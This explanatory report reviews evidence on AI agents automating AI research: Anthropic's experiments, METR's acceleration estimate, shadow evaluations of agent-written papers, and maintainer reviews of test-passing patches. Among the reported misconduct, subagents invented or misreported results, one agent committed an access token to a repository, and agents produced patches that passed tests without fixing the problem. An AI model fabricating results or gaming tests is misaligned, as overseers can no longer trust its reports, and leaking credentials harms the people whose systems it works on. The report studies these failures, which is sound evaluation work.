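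(S − F) / (C − F)

If, for illustration, the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the human researchers' 23% would mean a score of 64.6%, and the agents' 97% would mean 79.4%. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing findings with each other, and used about $18,000 of computation. Anthropic says that the agents designed every experiment and that people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

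People had a large role, since they chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents could then try hundreds of ideas and know straight away which ones had worked. The agents also had much more time, since two people working full-time for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This was a risk from the start, because a long search against one score can find methods suited to the particular models and data behind that score. Anthropic's post mentions no outside review of the agents' code in either experiment.

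Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried something similar in public in March 2026. He released an open-source program called autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Over about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes to code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. He reported that the useful changes also worked on a larger model, where together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, by about 11%. This is a much smaller number than 52, but outsiders can read the program and repeat the experiment. Testing the changes on a larger model also gives some protection against improvements that only help in the original test.

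In all three experiments, people had already turned a research question into a number. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions with no such number and got a much worse result.

### A test of Claude's judgment

Anthropic has also tried to measure whether Claude can make some of the decisions that researchers still make. It found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before each moment and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

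Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude now has better judgment than they do. The company acknowledges this, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these two kinds of moment were the only ones, the judge would prefer a model with win rates of 64% and 20% more than half the time overall only if people took a wrong turn in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that newer models are better at avoiding some human mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could run an investigation without adding mistakes of their own.

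### Papers that passed peer review

Earlier claims of automated research relied on conference reviewers. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes them up, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Sakana's staff had given the system the workshop's broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger number it had written. One paper scored above the workshop's bar for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. Sakana says such workshops accept around 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% for the main conference. Its staff judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

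Later that year, the start-up Intology announced that the main conference of ACL, the leading meeting on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. The conference accepts roughly a fifth of submissions, so this was a higher bar than in the earlier case. Intology said people had helped with figures, citations and formatting. But Zochi also worked on a problem with a clear score, since the paper presented a method for getting chatbots to break their rules over several turns of conversation, and it's easy to calculate how often such a method works. Both cases show that a system could produce a paper that some reviewers would accept, although acceptance is a weak test of whether the research is sound.

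### How much faster AI development has become

If agents now do so much of the work, AI development should be getting faster. Anthropic has set a threshold for this speedup, which it would reach when AI helps it make two years of research progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was below the threshold, with AI assistance making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

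The company's estimates then rose. The blogger thezvi, who follows the AI companies closely, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 was 1.5 times or more. A system card is the safety document that comes with a new model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the figure in the card for Haiku 5.5 at 1.7 times.

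Anthropic also invited METR to look at its internal data. METR spent 11 weeks doing so, interviewed about 15 employees, and published its report on 5 November. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Its estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

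Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. METR also warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look bigger.

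A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused the increase. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone took it to about 1.7. That would be just short of Anthropic's threshold, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be on either side. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

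METR's interviewees said that the acceleration came mainly from people working with AI assistants and less from fully autonomous work. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these guesses as very weak evidence, but they could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 55% of the process twelvefold would make the whole about twice as fast.

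Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

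Even so, METR's assessment is the best evidence for the developers' view, because METR doesn't sell the models and has seen data that the public hasn't. It should also count against more cautious forecasts, such as Greenblatt's expectation, reported by thezvi, that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Anthropic changed its position five days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't think that model met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the subject in an essay on 30 November. The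 partisan news site Freedom Bunker reports in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that he wrote that today's AI can't yet build its own successor unaided but may be able to in the near future. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research.

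## The view that judgment, not engineering, is what agents lack

Kirgis and colleagues, from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, wanted to test agents on research questions that had no numerical score, without relying on conference reviewers.

They call their method a shadow evaluation. They take a good paper that isn't public yet, give an agent its central question, and have the original authors grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

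### The two questions

Both original papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others, was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable ways of behaving. It asked whether researchers can break a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. One way to do this starts with a model whose weights are W₀ and trains it further on cheerful text, which gives new weights W₁. The difference

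d = W₁ − W₀

is then a direction that stands for cheerfulness. If traits behave like coordinates, adding the directions for cheerfulness and formality should produce a model that is both cheerful and formal. The agent had to find a method of changing weights, test whether the traits were independent and could be combined, and check whether they affected at least one behaviour it hadn't trained directly.

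The second project was the shift detector for models that make predictions from tables. The hard part is that many changes in the data do no harm. A hospital's patients may get older without the model's predictions getting worse, and staff would soon ignore a detector that went off every time. Let A be the model's accuracy on old data with known answers, and B its accuracy on the new data. The alarm should go off only when

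A − B > ε

where ε is the largest drop the user will accept. But nobody knows the right answers for the new data yet, so the detector can't calculate B and has to infer the drop from something else. The agent could look inside the model for clues. Its method also had to depend on something special about this kind of model, so a detector that worked equally well on older kinds wouldn't count.

### Six days and $3,000

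The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a high reasoning setting, using OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a Linux machine, access to the open web, credits for renting graphics processors (GPUs) and $3,000 to spend on the model itself. It could start subagents and check its remaining money and time at any time. Kirgis and colleagues told each agent to have its drafts reviewed by three outside AI reviewing tools and by a subagent that saw only the finished PDF.

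The researchers who wrote the original papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets that they thought were large enough. In two pilot runs with reasoning turned off, the agents settled on an approach too early and produced unreadable papers within a few days. For the main runs, the team therefore told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

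People intervened three times after the runs began. They patched a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. When the agents submitted papers that still listed next steps and that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", the team extended the original 120-hour deadline by 24 hours. Finally, the team asked the agents to rewrite the papers because the prose was hard to follow. People also supplied credentials and set up the code repository. None of this help included instructions on how to answer the questions, and the extension and the rewrite request gave the agents a better chance of a good grade.

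### What the original authors thought

The authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas | Shift detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, couldn't see why the agent had chosen its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and the results didn't hold up when the agent expanded the set to ten. He also distrusted the main measurement, which counted how many of the model's words came from a list for each trait. If you train a model on cheerful text and then count cheerful words, you may only find that it has learned the vocabulary. The agent also conceded in its headline result that changing the weights worked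 no better than an existing method, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs.

Viet Nguyen's main complaint about the detector paper was that the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. The agent instead proposed a more general test, which Nguyen thought was nearly identical to published methods. The test scored 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

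Both authors also praised some of the agents' work. They were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so its experiments were right about them, but its conclusion went much too far. Africa was surprised by one result. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

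### What the code and logs showed

The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and read all the code the agents had committed. The engineering was good. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, retrieved reviews by email and compiled complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing and restarting, the detector agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle the agents couldn't overcome.

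Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting work to make a conclusion look stronger. If anything, the agents were self-critical. The personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method and reported the result, even though it overturned the agent's own headline claim. A single script reproduced every result in the paper, although the repository, like many academic repositories, was a sprawl of folders rather than a set of reusable parts.

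The logs also contained some worse behaviour. In one run, the agent committed an access token, which works like a password, to the repository. Subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent caught all five before they reached the final papers, but the team had told it to double-check subagents' work. Without that instruction, it might have missed some.

An honest paper can still be unclear about what its author did. Nguyen found one statistical test for raising the alarm in the main text of the detector paper and a different one in an appendix, and he couldn't tell which had produced the results.

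### The five failures

Poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires did the most damage. The detector agent used real datasets but shifted them artificially, and it used data with naturally occurring shifts only in its final set of experiments. An experienced researcher would have known that reviewers would want natural shifts from the start. The agents' own reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

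The AI reviewers found many of the right problems. One called the personas agent's hand-picked traits "the friendliest possible case", which was close to Africa's criticism. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, narrowing their claims and dealing with minor comments, when the serious criticisms called for a different experiment. The detector agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in "Weak Reject". Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one. Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, but some of their coauthors think the agents had become locked into their first conclusions.

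The agents also rarely started over. The detector agent ruled out all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, then used the more than 100 hours it had left to write a paper arguing that the task was impossible. It could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but the agents seldom used subagents in this way. The personas agent tried a new method during the extra 24 hours, but by then it only had time for one nine-hour test, which failed. The agents were much better at correcting small errors. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse the detector paper's main finding, the detector agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

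A fourth problem was that the agents left much of their time and money unused. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, once its first method had shown some basic positive results. It spent just over a third of its model budget, and the detector agent spent about 40%. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts the spending at $1,130 and $1,235, which matches those shares. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents learn from human writing how long work takes, and don't realise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

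Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the runs went on. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, but only one agent used its credit.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. A scaffold could refuse any paper over nine pages, and could keep an agent working until its money ran out. It's harder to see what rule would make an agent notice that it had chosen the wrong data.

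### What the collaborators had predicted

Before anyone saw the results, the team asked for predictions from twelve collaborators who knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would get at least a weak accept, though one put it at 95%. They gave a median 60% chance to a more modest success, such as a defensible new answer or something that impressed the reviewer.

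| Prediction | Expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No, apart from the OpenClaw bug |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | The team found none |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers were too long |
| Misreporting or lying about an experiment | 4 of 11 | Only by subagents, and corrected |

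The collaborators expected worse engineering and less honesty from the agents than the experiment showed, but they were mostly right about the shortcuts. This makes it less likely that the team simply found what it expected to find. Without running the experiment, most people who study AI agents for a living would have described agents that got stuck on technical errors.

### Objections and replies

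Two papers are a very small sample, and both were empirical projects that needed a new idea. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that agents might do better on incremental research.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote, in a side comment he said he wouldn't include in a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. He and Nguyen are also coauthors of the study. But the AI reviewers, which had no rival paper of their own, rejected the agents' work too. The graders' position could explain why the scores were so low, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues invite other experts to judge the papers, although in August they were still withholding the agent's detector paper and its detailed logs because the original wasn't public.

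Another difficulty is that no human researcher attempted either question under the same limits. The original authors took months and used far more GPU time, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced a weak paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left most of their model budget unspent, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than their number. This is a good answer to the complaint about resources, but we still don't know how many people would have passed.

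The agents had to produce a paper. This may have pushed the detector agent towards its overconfident negative result, since "I tried six things and none of them worked" is reasonable to tell a colleague but makes a poor conference submission. In their completion reports, the agents did admit that their papers were below the standard they were aiming for.

The scaffold may also have affected the results. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the detector run and five in the personas run, and after each one the agent had to resume the project from its files and a short summary of the error. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs failed in the same ways despite having very different numbers of them. That is weak evidence with only two runs, and the run with more resets also scored lower, though only by a point.

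A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of team members Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, objected that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as much as on the model, and the team agreed. The team had also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs, but Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems.

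The best reply was to repeat the detector project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, its maker's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, a loop gave it a fresh review of its paper and set it to work again. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly and only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found and used a dataset with a real shift, a clear improvement. But the final paper again reported a negative result with no new contribution, and it had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about how bad the third paper was, because Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the original authors for that paper.

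They also point to an earlier experiment of their own, described in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. They asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involves steps that coding benchmarks leave out, such as signing the app. An agent running Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw did this on its own, so a similar set-up with an older model could finish a long practical job. However, the two experiments differ in difficulty as well as in open-endedness, since a simple app is much easier to produce than a NeurIPS paper.

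The team's views are another reason for caution. Some core members are well known for arguing that AI won't soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they chose the papers, designed the runs and interpreted the logs. They disclose this in the paper, recruited coauthors who disagree with them, and say they would like to have such critics on the core team next time.

### Tests with newer models

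Opus 4.8 is no longer among the best models, and the team couldn't properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models, including Opus 5. In the pilots, the same model wrote much better papers with reasoning turned on, which gives some reason to expect progress.

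In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, agents write follow-ups to recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises the results. Nine agents each attempted 15 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers in three stages, for integrity, completeness and whether they met the standard a scientist in the field would expect. No paper passed all three stages, and only 21 passed the integrity stage. Kirgis and colleagues reached a milder verdict on honesty, and these results suggest that their agents' good conduct may not be typical.

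A paper passes a stage only if it meets every criterion. According to Inc. Russia, Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity stage and the only fully complete paper, so newer models seem to be better. However, Astra also graded the papers. When scientists checked the grading, they always agreed with it on whether a paper had followed the requested direction, but only about two-thirds of the time on scientific quality. Astra's median working time was 1.3 hours, although there was no time limit. The slowest agents did badly, so stopping early may not explain the papers' weaknesses.

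In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents choose what to study. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, read five of the resulting papers. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they said the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design, so an agent that picks questions like this will rarely be wrong but won't find out much.

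The largest set of agent-written papers comes from the research platform alphaXiv, where almost a thousand agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports a blind comparison of 202 of them with recent papers by people. Two AI judges gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers. The human papers scored higher on novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04). These scores fit the view that agents lack judgment, but the gaps in novelty and significance are small, and AI judges may not be good at recognising important ideas. The organisers also noticed that agents often chose familiar topics and minor variations on existing tests.

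Epoch AI has tested the broader question with its own evaluation, InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" based on the early evidence.

### Whether open-ended research sets the pace

A lack of judgment in agents would slow AI progress only if open-ended research is on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the whole process takes. Kirgis and colleagues leave open whether it is, but Kapoor and Narayanan take a firmer position in AI as Normal Technology. They expect agents to bring quick gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, but don't think this will lead to explosive progress. They argue that even a hundredfold speedup of the parts that suit AI would make the whole process only slightly faster if the other bottlenecks are hard to remove.

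By Amdahl's law, speeding up half of a process a hundredfold makes the whole process about twice as fast, but speeding up 90% of it by the same factor makes the whole about nine times as fast. The argument therefore depends on how much of AI research is open-ended, and neither side has a good estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan add that new bottlenecks may appear as old ones disappear. Computing power and data from real-world experiments are two candidates.

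*Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher's personal essay, takes nearly the opposite view. Its author agrees that models haven't come up with simple, neat ideas, but thinks that ideas and taste "may not matter significantly" for automated research. He expects the other obstacles he lists, such as debugging and judging images, to be overcome within a year. Greenblatt similarly suspects that fast engineers with ordinary taste could achieve a great deal.

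The shadow evaluations can't settle this, because they test complete delegation. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because many forecasts assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents and judge the results. But the Anthropic employees whom METR interviewed said that most of their speedup came from people working alongside AI. A person who checked in briefly once a day, as Greenblatt suggested for his software projects, could have told the detector agent to use real data, or to start again while it still had 100 hours. Adding brief check-ins to a shadow evaluation would show how much of the agents' failure they could prevent.

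Agents have not mastered engineering. In a later report with data up to October, OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that they did better at analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). If engineering were easy for agents and judgment hard, we would expect results closer to the reverse. The results may differ from those of the shadow evaluations partly because agents there wrote their own code from scratch and could choose experiments they were able to run, while an agent at OpenAI has to make its code work inside a large system that other people built and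 still have to maintain.

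## Whether code that passes tests would pass review

Changes to a large shared system usually need approval from its maintainers. In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a change to the code by opening a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it or asks for revisions. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a merge. METR has twice measured the difference between passing tests and being fit to merge, using patches that agents wrote for real issues.

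### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. The agent worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python tool for testing software. The projects' own developers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. As in SWE-bench Verified, the grader ran hidden tests taken from the human fix on the agent's code.

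The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found that none could be merged as submitted, including the four that had passed every test.

| Defect | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
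| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these five defects. The submissions that passed were much more likely to have a working main function, but their documentation, formatting and test coverage were about as bad as the others'. But each submission in the last column counts for 25 percentage points, so only very large differences between the columns mean much.

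METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The agent had still done useful work, since 26 minutes is a third of the time the original developers took. The estimates are rough because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without asking the developers.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The agent's version checks the type of every input, which the human version doesn't. It also checks whether the character count is zero just after adding one to it, so the condition is never true. This check doesn't change the output, so no test would catch it, but a maintainer would have to read it and work out what it was for.

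Both projects are mature and have hundreds of contributors, so they need strict standards. METR points out that agents might do better on the many less demanding projects. The judges were METR's own staff, who knew that an agent had written the code.

### Four maintainers and 95 issues

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) fixed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one maintains pytest (a testing framework). The study covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, all from these three projects.

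The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files, then uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would in their normal work. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable.

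METR mixed in 47 golden patches, the human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew some of the patches came from people, but METR didn't tell them which ones, or that the projects had already accepted those patches. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old fix or recognise an AI's style.

The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. Projects normally use continuous integration, which automatically runs tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR couldn't keep this working on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to judge the rest by reading the code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

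This second change probably helped the agents a lot. In the 2025 study, every submission that passed still lacked adequate tests. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests from five commercial coding agents and classified 80.2% as having weak explicit checks or none. Such tests run the code but barely check the result, so they may pass even when the code is wrong. Banik classified the changes by syntax, which can miss checks made elsewhere, but the share is large enough to suggest that a normal review would have found more to reject.

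The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches. The main result is based on the 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good code was failing the tests. Press accounts such as LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* give only the total, which makes the main sample look larger than it was.

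### Why the gap is 24 points or 35

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, although their projects had merged all of them. On average, they judged a golden patch to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, so METR concludes that much of the disagreement was about taste in the final details.

An agent therefore shouldn't need a 100% acceptance rate to count as equal to the human fixes. METR divides each model's rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is

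34% / 68% = 50%

The test scores need no adjustment, because every golden patch passes the tests. Let G be the share of issues on which a model passes the tests, and M the share on which maintainers would also merge its patch. Averaged over the five models, METR found

G − M = 34.9 points

G − M/0.68 = 24.2 points

Both gaps come from the same reviews of the same patches. The second is smaller only because the adjustment raises the maintainers' figure, M. Together, the two equations imply that G was about 58% and M about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

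Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after adjusting for noise. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of such patches even after this adjustment. On these averages, the adjusted rejection rate would be closer to 42%, though it varies between models.

The adjustment also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch by mistake. Suppose they accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If a share p of the patches that passed the tests is good, then

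0.39 = 0.68p + 0.10(1 − p)

which makes p almost exactly one half. METR's round number is therefore reasonable, but the data can't fix it very precisely.

The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 golden patches. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even at the low end, the code does much better on the tests than it does with maintainers.

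The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest gap may reflect that reviewer's strictness as much as the code itself. Maintainers saw several models' patches for the same issue, but METR checked and found no sign that the maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they went on.

Simon Ritter, an executive at the software company Azul, objected in an interview with LeadDev that good style is largely a matter of the maintainer's opinion. But the same reviewers applied the same opinions to the golden patches and accepted far more of them, which answers much of his objection. The comparison with people is still unfair, because a developer may have revised a golden patch several times in response to a maintainer's comments, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. A commenter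 on LessWrong guessed that maintainers accept fewer than half of human pull requests at the first attempt, but METR's data can't show whether that is true.

METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. It also used only one scaffold, and the runs it used predate a major upgrade to that scaffold by Epoch AI. Epoch AI says the upgrade significantly improved models' scores. METR guesses that a better scaffold would raise test scores and merge rates by about the same amount.

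### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards. A more serious reason was that the patch broke other code, and the most serious was that it didn't solve the problem in the issue at all, even though it had passed the issue's tests.

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 3.7 Sonnet also produced more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. They accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 passed the tests more often, but much of the gain came from patches that maintainers rejected for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many issues as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was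 much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark that follows software projects through a series of changes, an agent working on a compiler deleted part of an interface that the written specification required. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere in the program happened to catch the resulting error. Anyone who later tried to build on the deleted part would have found it missing.

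How much these flaws matter for research depends on how the code is used. A researcher can tolerate bad formatting and missing documentation in a script they will run only once. Breaking other code matters more in a training system that dozens of people share. Code that passes its tests but doesn't do what its author intended is a problem everywhere, perhaps most of all in an experiment, where it can produce a plausible but wrong result.

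### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible to solve.

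In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when drawing diagrams. The human fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked its solution.

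In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't described in the issue. For example, a developer had fixed three bugs in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library, with a single pull request. The benchmark gave agents a description of only one bug but tested for all three. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is far higher, but the two organisations sampled very different problems. OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. The roughly 82 flawed problems it found make up 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's patches weren't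 a random sample either, because they came from a pilot and a later check, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

The effect of the flaws on METR's gap depends on how good the patches rejected by the tests were. As an extreme case, suppose agents failed all of OpenAI's flawed problems only because of the tests, and maintainers would have liked those patches as much as the ones that passed.

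| Assumption about patches that fail the tests | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|
| Maintainers would reject all of them (METR's main analysis) | 24 points |
| Maintainers would accept 1 in 27 | About 22 points |
| Maintainers would like those on flawed problems as much as patches that pass | About 15 points |

So flawed tests could explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Fixing them also wouldn't make the tests a better guide to what maintainers accept. In this extreme case, repairing the flawed problems would raise agents' test scores by 16 points but their adjusted merge rate by only about 9, widening the gap to 31 points. Maintainers also rejected many of the 265 patches that passed, and that finding doesn't depend on the failing patches.

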